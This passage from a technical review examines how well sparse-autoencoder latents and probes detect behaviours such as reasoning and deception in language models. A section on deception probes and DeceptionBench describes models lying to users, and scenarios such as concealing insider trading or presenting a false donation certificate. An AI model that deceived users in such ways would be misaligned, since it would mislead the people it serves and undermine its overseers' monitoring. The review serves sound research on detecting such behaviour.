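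Galichin and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of 65,536 latents for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They read examples of the top 200 latents and accepted 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, or reflection on earlier steps. All the examples came from reasoning text, so reading them could show whether a latent fires more on doubt than on other parts of the reasoning, but not whether it also fires on text without reasoning.

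They had two other kinds of evidence. One was that steering some of the latents improved the model's answers. The best result was on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems solved. Results on another benchmark, MATH-500, are harder to interpret. They tried all 46 latents on it, picked the nine that did best plus one that shortened the reasoning, and reported gains of up to 2.2 points on the same benchmark, so some of that gain is probably luck.

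The other evidence came from training dictionaries on different combinations of model and text. None of the 46 latents had a close match in a dictionary for the base model, which had no training in reasoning. After further training of that dictionary on reasoning text, still processed by the base model, 4% had a match. When the reasoning model processed the reasoning text instead, 51% or 60% had a match, depending on the order of training. This counts against the latents simply detecting words, since the base model had processed the same words. However, a model trained to write "wait" and "alternatively" at certain points may well develop new latents for when to write them, and these might track a way of writing rather than the reasoning itself.

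### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested directly whether candidates like these respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it. Their main experiments used two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model, for which they reused Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. They ranked that dictionary's latents by Cohen's *d* instead of ReasonScore, so their candidates may not include the 46.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, the researchers kept the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from web text, using passages of at most 64 tokens. They then found the tokens in the reasoning text that most activated each latent, and inserted a few of them into web text in eight different ways. The simplest ways put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced random words with them. Others inserted short phrases, or a token together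 with the words that usually come before it.

They compared each candidate's activity on 500 passages with the insertion and 500 without, and classified the candidate by its strongest result. Their 14 main combinations add up to 1,400 candidates, though some latents appear more than once:

| Effect of the insertion | Cohen's *d* | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
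| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Across the 14 main combinations, the share of candidates that showed at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90%. In the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ranking scores, the range was 43% to 96%. The abstract gives the 45% to 90% range for all 22 combinations.

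A small effect is weak evidence that a latent mainly detects words, since the average may have moved by only a fifth of the typical spread. If only large effects count, the range for the main combinations is 23% to 66%. Picking the strongest of eight results matters little here, although it resembles the mistake of reporting lucky latents. With 500 passages in each group, a *d* of 0.2 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

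In the layer of the larger Gemma model where the insertions affected the fewest candidates, adding a few tokens to web text still raised the candidates' mean activity from 417 to 550, 94% of the way to the 558 measured on real reasoning. Their median activity rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning. A few very active latents therefore probably account for much of the change in the mean.

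### Counterexamples written by a model

The 364 candidates that barely reacted to inserted tokens could still have been latents for reasoning. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each combination, 248 in total, and used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that activated a candidate most, and it proposed a description of the pattern that the candidate responds to. It then wrote two kinds of text:

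- Text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning. This counted as a false positive if the candidate's peak activity was more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning.
- Paraphrases of reasoning that had strongly activated the candidate, with the same content in different words. These counted as false negatives if the peak was below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds. It then judged whether the candidate was a genuine reasoning latent. None of the 248 passed, and Gemini concluded with high confidence that 236 of them responded to something else. None of the 126 candidates tested in the other eight combinations passed either.

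Many of the candidates responded to the way people announce a plan, and others to formal academic phrases such as "We are given". One latent fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to", including in a passage about removing the core of an apple. Another fired when someone planned to check a car's tyres, but it did not fire on a clear case of reasoning, a paraphrase about sharing 17 sweets between two children that included the calculation "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind".

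### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a dictionary might represent a cue, such as the word "wait", more readily than the reasoning around it. They model the activation vector during reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents the cue, which is the same every time. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has a latent for each of them, so it could reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

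With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best solution shrinks the amount in each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is concentrated in one direction, so it survives as $a - \lambda/2$ as long as *a* is larger than $\lambda/2$. The rest is divided among many directions, and each one may hold too little to survive. The theorem limits how much of it remains, measured as average squared length:

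$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the list of latent activities for every direction except the cue. The limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and $\lambda$ be 0.4, so that every direction loses 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. An exact formula in the proof gives the share that remains of everything else:

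| Directions sharing the rest | Typical amount in each | Share of squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

A similar result holds for dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. If a language model also had one stable direction for "I am working something out", then by the same calculation that direction would be preserved as easily as the cue. The experiments were meant to test whether such a direction exists. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, whereas a real autoencoder learns its directions during training. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their tests, which seems right.

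### Are there no reasoning latents?

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In one example meant to contain no reasoning, a prisoner hides from the guards and works out how to escape through a ventilation shaft. Choosing steps that lead to a goal is arguably reasoning, and a latent for planning should fire on it.

Some paraphrases have the opposite problem because they remove the target behaviour. One latent fired on a passage that set out which aspects of AI ethics to consider and then started with training data. The paraphrase kept only the conclusion, that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a latent for deliberation should not fire on it. The paraphrase about sweets is fairer because it keeps the calculation. Gemini both wrote these texts and made the final judgement, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether a latent with an agreed meaning could pass the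 same procedure.

The procedure is also very hard for a latent to pass. Over ten rounds, Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes. A latent that wrongly fired on just 10% of the texts designed to fool it would be expected to produce five false positives, yet it might still have high precision on ordinary data. The results therefore show that the candidates are not pure reasoning latents, but they don't measure how precise the candidates would be as detectors.

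Passages of 64 tokens may also be too short to show some kinds of reasoning, such as returning to an assumption made a page earlier. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many latents, or latents that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

They also steered three of the top candidates in the larger Gemma model. Accuracy never improved, and on one set of science questions it fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the steering probably just disrupted the model. This doesn't contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues reported, because the models and latents were different.

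Separating reasoning from web text is a poor test of whether a latent represents reasoning. Hundreds of candidates passed it, but none of those tested further passed the later tests. The evidence that no reasoning latent exists is much weaker. A latent for "First, I need to" could even be a useful detector of reasoning as long as the model keeps announcing its plans that way. Its precision would drop if people used the phrase for other purposes, and its recall would drop if the model changed its style.

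### Hard negatives for deception

For deception, good hard negatives contain something that looks like a lie but involve no attempt to mislead anyone. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues built several sets of this kind to test two existing probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. One probe had learned from facts that the model completed honestly or deceptively, as instructed. The other had learned from role-played characters with a reason to lie. Every reply in the new sets was honest by the researchers' definition, so every alarm was a false positive:

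| Set | What the model does | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Says the opposite of the truth in an obviously ironic tone | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Gives a false answer because the game requires it | 87–100% |
| Recital | Recites a deceptive line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | States what a 14th-century farmer would believe | 4% and 96% |
| Alien | Describes Earth as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% |
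| Paraphrase or translation | Rewords or translates someone else's deceptive line | Below 36% |

Even if one of these probes caught every real lie, its precision on equal numbers of lies and recitals would be only 50% to 53%. The training examples also made a large difference on the medieval peasant set. The probe trained on role play flagged 96% of the replies and the other flagged 4%, though both are supposed to detect the same thing.

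The lower rates do not necessarily show that the probes detected honesty. In the sample reply for the alien, the visitor correctly names Russia as the largest country, so that set may contain few false statements. The sample paraphrase and translation both add comments about the task. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over the whole reply, so those comments could have diluted a high score on the deceptive line.

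The same sets would work for latents. The recital set is especially useful because it reuses the model's earlier lies. A researcher can compare a latent's activity on the same sentence when the model says it to mislead someone and when it recites it on request. A latent that responds only to the words of the reply would fire equally in both cases. If the activity differs, the researcher would still need to check why, because the prompts also differ and the latent might be responding to the mention of an actor or a rehearsal. Gupta and colleagues recommend matching positive and negative examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest mistakes to the negatives.

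The positive examples need checking as well. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, and found that 27 had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. According to the scoring notes, the donation never took place and the model should refuse. The prompt omits the fact that there was no donation, so a model that hands over the certificate isn't lying. If a study counts that reply as deception, a latent for tax fraud as a topic will gain measured precision by firing on it, and a latent for actual lying will lose measured recall by correctly not firing.

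## Why does one latent respond to unrelated things?

Hard negatives resemble the behaviour, so testing on them can't show whether a latent also fires on something unrelated. For example, a test containing only lies and near-lies wouldn't show that a latent that fires on lies also fires on knitting patterns. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to separate unrelated concepts into different latents, but some latents remain polysemantic, partly because a dictionary may have too few latents for all the concepts in a model.

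### Two rare concepts, one latent

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. That is 1,000 firings in 10 million tokens. The latent's precision for each concept depends on how common the other one is, as these made-up counts show:

| Collection | Socrates | Los Angeles | Precision for Socrates | Precision for Los Angeles |
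|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 200 | 800 | 20% | 80% |
| Philosophy | 1,990 | 10 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Film news | 5 | 1,995 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

The latent catches every mention of both, so its recall is 100% in every row. If it fires equally strongly on both, raising the threshold won't improve its precision. Someone who tested it as a Socrates detector on philosophy texts would measure 99.5% precision, but its precision on the web would be only 20%. Reading a random sample of the web pages on which it fires would reveal the problem.

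Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with too few latents must either leave some concepts out or make some latents cover several. A small calculation shows when training would favour each outcome. Suppose two concepts are equally common, never occur together, and each adds a vector of length 1 to the activations. The dictionary has one latent left for both. Its direction can match one concept or lie halfway between them. This is the total squared error over one occurrence of each concept:

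| Angle between the concepts | Latent matches one concept | Latent lies halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At 90°, merging the concepts doesn't reduce the error, and it increases the sparsity penalty by raising the total activity from 1 to 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the dictionary drops one concept, as seems to have happened with the missing London boroughs. At 60°, merging cuts the error by a third and is still the better option with a penalty of λ = 0.2.

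Latents should therefore tend to mix concepts whose directions overlap, even if the overlap is unrelated to the behaviour the researcher is looking for. For example, Socrates and Los Angeles are both proper names, and a lie and a sales brochure may both sound confident. Training doesn't always find the arrangement with the lowest loss, so overlap may not explain some mixtures.

### Concepts that occur together

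Narrow dictionaries also mix concepts that often appear in the same text, which researchers call feature hedging. Suppose half of all fiction involves deceit, and a dictionary has a latent for fiction but none for deceit. Fiction adds (1, 0) to the activations and deceit adds (0, 1). For simplicity, assume the latent's activity is 1 on all fiction.

If the latent's direction is (1, 0), it reconstructs honest stories perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on deceitful ones, for an average of 0.5. If its direction is (1, 0.5), the squared error is 0.25 on both. The second direction halves the average error, so training mixes some deceit into the fiction latent. If the dictionary had a separate latent for deceit, mixing the two would no longer reduce this error.

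If the encoder tilts the same way, the latent activates half as strongly on a lie outside fiction as on an honest story. A search that ranks latents by their activation on lies told to users could then return this fiction latent, although it is only partly related to deceit. Steering with it would push the model towards both storytelling and deceit.

### Weak activations

A latent can also respond weakly to concepts other than the one its direction represents. Because of superposition, the directions of many unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If the cosine between two directions is 0.2, a concept with a strength of 10 adds 2 to the other latent's value. With an offset of −3, the latent would stay silent when one such concept is present but fire when two are. A more negative offset would prevent this but would also silence the latent on faint cases of its own concept.

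Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, examined weak activations with an intruder test like the one for the protein model, using four text excerpts that activate a latent and one that doesn't. They sorted each latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups and drew all four activating excerpts from the same group. They took the test themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

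They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the top deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Weak activations were harder to interpret but still far from random.

In a second version, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. If a latent only marked whether one concept was present, its deciles would look alike and the evaluator would do no better than chance. When four excerpts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. With one strong excerpt among weak ones, it did no better than chance. This is probably because strong activations share something that weak ones lack, while the weak ones are too varied for a strong one to stand out. Concepts that come in degrees, such as how angry a text is, could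 also account for some of the difference.

A high score in the first version doesn't prove that a latent has only one meaning, however. Imagine an ideal evaluator and a latent that fires equally often on Socrates and Los Angeles:

| Subjects of the four activating excerpts | How often | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 12.5% | 100% |
| Two of each | 37.5% | 100%, since only the intruder has no partner |
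| Three and one | 50% | 50%, since two excerpts have no partner |

The evaluator would succeed 75% of the time, which is better than Paulo and Belrose did on real latents. Intruder tests are better at finding latents with no clear pattern than latents with two clear ones.

### One meaning that looks like two

Some latents appear polysemantic only because their labels are too narrow. Templeton and colleagues studied a latent for code errors that fired on both a misspelt variable name and division by zero. If it were labelled "typing errors", division by zero would seem unrelated.

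Neurons can be misleading in the same way. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also had seemingly unrelated activations. Many of these came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

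The John neuron has two unrelated triggers but only one effect. Someone studying how the model recalls names could reasonably call it monosemantic, but using it to detect password cracking would still produce false positives on questions about the Bible, even if a broader label explained them.

Words with several senses cause a different confusion. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a latent for Gemma 2 9B that fires on "cookies" in recipes and in text about web browsers. If the latent represents the word itself, it has one coherent meaning, and the ambiguity is in English. If it represents both baking and online tracking, it is polysemantic. Its firing on "cookies" is consistent with either explanation, so a researcher could also test "biscuits" and "browser tracking data". A latent for the word alone should not fire on either.

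Levinson treats the cookies latent as a blend and tries to prevent such blends with a second, smaller autoencoder. The second autoencoder learns to rebuild the directions of the main dictionary's latents from a small set of shared parts. During training, each main latent $i$ incurs a penalty:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i-\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the rebuilt version, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. A direction that is easy to build from shared parts gets a penalty close to 1, so training pushes the main latents towards directions that are harder to build from those parts.

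With the penalty, the dictionary had one latent for edible cookies and two for web cookies, but neither Gemma dictionary had finished training. The results are firmer in GPT-2 large, where Levinson scored labels by having a judge model distinguish real excerpts from altered ones, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. The penalty raised the average score from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The gain is statistically clear but too small to matter much when choosing a latent.

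The examples are also weaker evidence of blending than they seem. Levinson argues that a blended latent should often fire with several distinct latents in the new dictionary, and the cookies latent does. But a latent for the word "cookies" would do the same if the new dictionary split the word by sense. In GPT-2, a latent for "too" with a label score of 0.727 split into two latents that scored 0.681 and 0.174.

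A latent whose direction can be broken into parts isn't necessarily polysemantic. In earlier work that Levinson describes, a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". A latent that fires only when all three are present could be a very precise detector of Einstein.

### Testing ambiguous words

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, turned word senses into a test called PS-Eval. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as the space astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the most active latent on the word was the same in both sentences:

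| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | True positive | False positive |
| Different top latents | False negative | True negative |

The measures only make sense together. A dictionary whose top latent always represented the word itself would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67, without separating any senses. A dictionary whose top latent was random would almost always give different latents for different meanings, but also for matching meanings.

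In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries did better, but the gains levelled off at about 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. Dictionaries from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers onwards separated different meanings better, which suggests that the model works out a word's sense gradually. It therefore makes sense to search beyond the early layers for a behaviour that depends on context.

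Minegishi and colleagues also found that the basic ReLU autoencoder had a higher F1 than two newer types designed to reconstruct activations more efficiently. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still be worse at separating meanings. But by default they trained the autoencoders on sentences from the collection that PS-Eval comes from, so the ranking may not hold for autoencoders in public catalogues.

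PS-Eval considers only the top latent, as its developers acknowledge. Several relevant latents fire at once on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", so a dictionary could represent a word's sense in its second or third most active latent and still fail the test. The top latent doesn't always represent a sense, either. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the tokens it promoted most included "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics". PS-Eval measures how well a dictionary separates the senses of a word, but it can't find a latent that mixes Socrates with Los Angeles, because those concepts don't share a word.

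### Rare triggers and dominant latents

The examples of Socrates and Los Angeles come from Zhang and Wang's critique of tests that use random text. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing at all in a random sample of 1,000. If it doesn't fire, a scorer that always predicts no firing would make the label "Socrates" appear perfect, and would do the same for an unrelated label such as "bananas".

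Their alternative, DAME, samples texts according to the latent's activity. Each question contains one text with low activity, one with medium and one with high. A language model uses the latent's label to put the three in order. The score is the share of questions with the order exactly right, and guessing would give about 17%.

DAME solves the problem of having no positive examples, but it can still miss a rare second trigger. If Los Angeles accounted for only 2% of the latent's firings, a sample of ten firings would miss it 82% of the time. The latent could then seem to detect only Socrates, even though Los Angeles caused most of its false positives.

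Zhang and Wang also argue that averages over a dictionary hide problems in the latents that are active most. They measure a latent's dominance as its share of the total activity:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x})}$$

If two latents fire with activities of 2 and 1, their dominance is 67% and 33%. Zhang and Wang averaged each latent's dominance over many inputs, divided each dictionary's latents into four equal groups by that average, and scored a sample from every group. They tested more than 600 dictionaries and 28,000 latents.

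The most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and about a third of the dictionaries did not show it. In dictionaries that keep a fixed number of latents active, the most dominant quarter scored 59.2% and the least dominant quarter 64.6%, but in JumpReLU dictionaries, the type Gemma Scope uses, the most dominant quarter scored slightly higher than the others.

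A low score may also reflect a poor label rather than a mixed latent. Zhang and Wang dealt with this by testing 210 dictionaries on artificial data with known concepts, so they needed no labels. Dominant latents were again less likely to fire on only one concept.

They describe dominant latents as "those contributing most to model computation", but dominance measures only a latent's share of activity, and a very active latent could have little effect on the output. This is a reason to distrust a search candidate that is active on nearly everything, even if it ranks highly.

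### Latents that fire all the time

Some latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. If a latent fired independently on 10% of tokens, it would fire at least once in 99.5% of 50-token replies. Counting any activity as a detection would flag nearly every reply, so the latent's precision would be close to the behaviour's base rate. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were a by-product of training, and some tried to remove them.

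Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions that dense latents used from one layer's activations, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones still appeared. Dense latents therefore seem to come from something in the model's activations, although this doesn't show that each one has a single meaning.

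Many of them came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for each end of the same line. Sun and colleagues identified jobs for some of them:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- Some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some help to control how uncertain the model is about the next token.

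Signals such as position are useful to the model all the time, so it is no surprise that latents for them fire so often. A dense latent that tracks one of these signals can look polysemantic because its examples cover every subject.

Another group of latents seems to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents track whichever idea is currently active. They steered the model with this pair and had a judge decide which latent's examples the result resembled. The judge could not tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. This was one of the most successful pairs, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out an abstract meaning that stays the same across texts.

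If a search uses only one scenario, a latent of this kind could easily seem specific to the target behaviour. In transcripts about insider trading, it might fire when the model started hiding the trade, and so have high precision. In another scenario, it might fire on mentions of the weather. Testing on several unrelated scenarios, as Ferrando and colleagues did with four types of name, would reveal this.

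Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. Their results justify keeping dense latents in a dictionary, but a researcher who wants a detector still has good reason to exclude them, or at least set a high threshold.

### Searching neurons instead

The late-2026 argument about neurons offers a different explanation for much apparent polysemanticity. Cammarata calls it recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

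Cammarata also retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. Superposition would have predicted that they pack unrelated concepts together instead.

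The evidence for language models is less settled. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires in a passage, but their negative examples are random text, the easiest kind to rule out. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the confusing weak activations have little effect on the model's performance.

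inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about models of this kind, which send each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. In two such models, a simple clustering of the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

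If the argument holds, researchers could search neurons with the same scores they use for latents, without training a dictionary or losing whatever it fails to reconstruct. Shone and Dunlap tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), choosing neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly, their descriptions and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

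Dictionaries could still help find a target behaviour even if neurons were cleaner. A neuron that covers a broad concept, such as falsehood in general, may be coherent and still have low precision for a model's lies to its users, while a large dictionary might contain a narrower latent. Comparing latents with neurons takes little effort, and if the best neuron detects a behaviour as well as the best latent on the same held-out examples, the dictionary has added nothing to that search.

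## Why is one concept spread over several latents?

Searching for the single best latent works only if the dictionary represents the behaviour with one latent, and often it doesn't. Larger dictionaries tend to split a concept into narrower latents, and the sparsity penalty can stop a general latent from firing on cases that a more specific one covers. The model may therefore represent a behaviour well even though every latent for it looks like a poor detector.

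### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents. The dictionary of 4 million had two in its place, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new latents have directions close to the original's, but each represents something more specific.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and some researchers may prefer having two. Splitting becomes a problem when a search scores each latent separately.

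Take an invented latent that fires on 800 of 1,000 deceptive replies and 80 of 1,000 honest ones. In a larger dictionary, ten latents replace it, one for lies about money, one for lies about the model's abilities, and so on. Each fires on 80 deceptive replies, with no overlap, and on 2 honest ones. Both dictionaries also have a latent for apologetic phrases, which fires on 400 deceptive replies and 200 honest ones. If every latent is simply on or off, they score as follows:

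| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC | Ratio of firing frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in general | 91% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Each of the ten parts | 98% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 40 |
| Apologetic phrases | 67% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2 |

In the small dictionary, the deception latent has by far the highest F1 and ROC-AUC. In the large one, the latent for apologetic phrases scores higher than all ten parts on both metrics, so a researcher might conclude that the dictionary has no better latent. Ranking by the ratio of firing frequencies puts the parts first, but it also favours rare latents that scored well by luck.

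Small test sets make this worse. With 100 replies of each kind, one of the ten parts would typically fire on eight deceptive replies and no honest ones. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.007, but a Bonferroni correction for 16,000 latents requires one below about 0.000003. The latent would fail the test even though almost all the replies it fires on are deceptive.

Dictionaries can also divide a concept by combining it with others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, which divides "blue" among three latents. A large dictionary could have latents for deception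 in finance and deception in romance, but none for deception in general.

### An S latent that ignores "short"

In feature absorption, the general latent still exists but stops firing on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues found this while studying how models identify a word's first letter, a task where the right answer is always clear. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at the word "dog".

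In one dictionary of 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. The other examples for latent 1085 are all variants of that word, such as "SHORT".

The researchers then tested whether latent 1085 had taken over the job of representing the letter:

1. They trained a probe to recognise words that start with S, which gave them a direction for that concept. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.
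2. They set each latent to zero on "short" and measured how much the model's preference for the answer "S" fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.
3. They removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. The effect disappeared.

Latent 1085 therefore represents both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with S. Someone who looked only at examples for latent 6510 would have no reason to suspect this.

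### Why training favours absorption

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each add a direction of length 1 to the activations, at right angles to each other. A dictionary can represent them in two ways:

| Word | Separate: S latent | Separate: "short" latent | Absorbed: S latent | Absorbed: "short" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the absorbed version, the direction of the "short" latent is the sum of the two original directions. Both versions reconstruct the two words perfectly, but absorption reduces the total activity on "short" from 2 to 1.

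Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption $\delta$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average activity of the two latents is

$$p_{short}(2-\delta) + p_{other}$$

where $p_{short}$ is how often "short" occurs and $p_{other}$ is how often other words with S occur. As long as "short" occurs at all, more absorption means a lower penalty. The proof leaves out the weighting by direction length that Templeton and colleagues used. With that weighting, the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41, so absorption still pays, though less.

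The argument applies to any general concept that is always present when a specific one is. The made-up dictionary in the first section had the same structure, and its "Bridges" latent did not activate on a question about the Golden Gate Bridge.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution, so Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four concepts. One was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the concepts were independent, the autoencoder learned a clean latent for each. But when one of the rarer concepts occurred only with the common one, the common concept's latent stopped firing on those cases. Those cases are a fifth of the common concept's occurrences, so the latent's recall would fall from 100% to 80% while its precision stayed at 100%.

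Absorption can also be partial. When the common concept varied in strength, its latent typically still fired when the rarer one was present, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. In another test, the rarer concept occurred without the common one 5% of the time, and the common concept's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. This matters for behaviours because a specific topic rarely guarantees that a behaviour will occur. Partial absorption also means that raising a latent's threshold to improve its precision could discard correct but weakened activations.

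### How common it is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then identified the main latent for the letter and added another whenever it raised F1 by more than 0.03, so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary splitting for absorption. They collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other and that latent's direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

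Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a dictionary of 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 fire on each token. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average scores between 26% and 36% for autoencoders at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, with wide variation around each average.

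The original method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs the answer, so changing the activations at the word has little effect.

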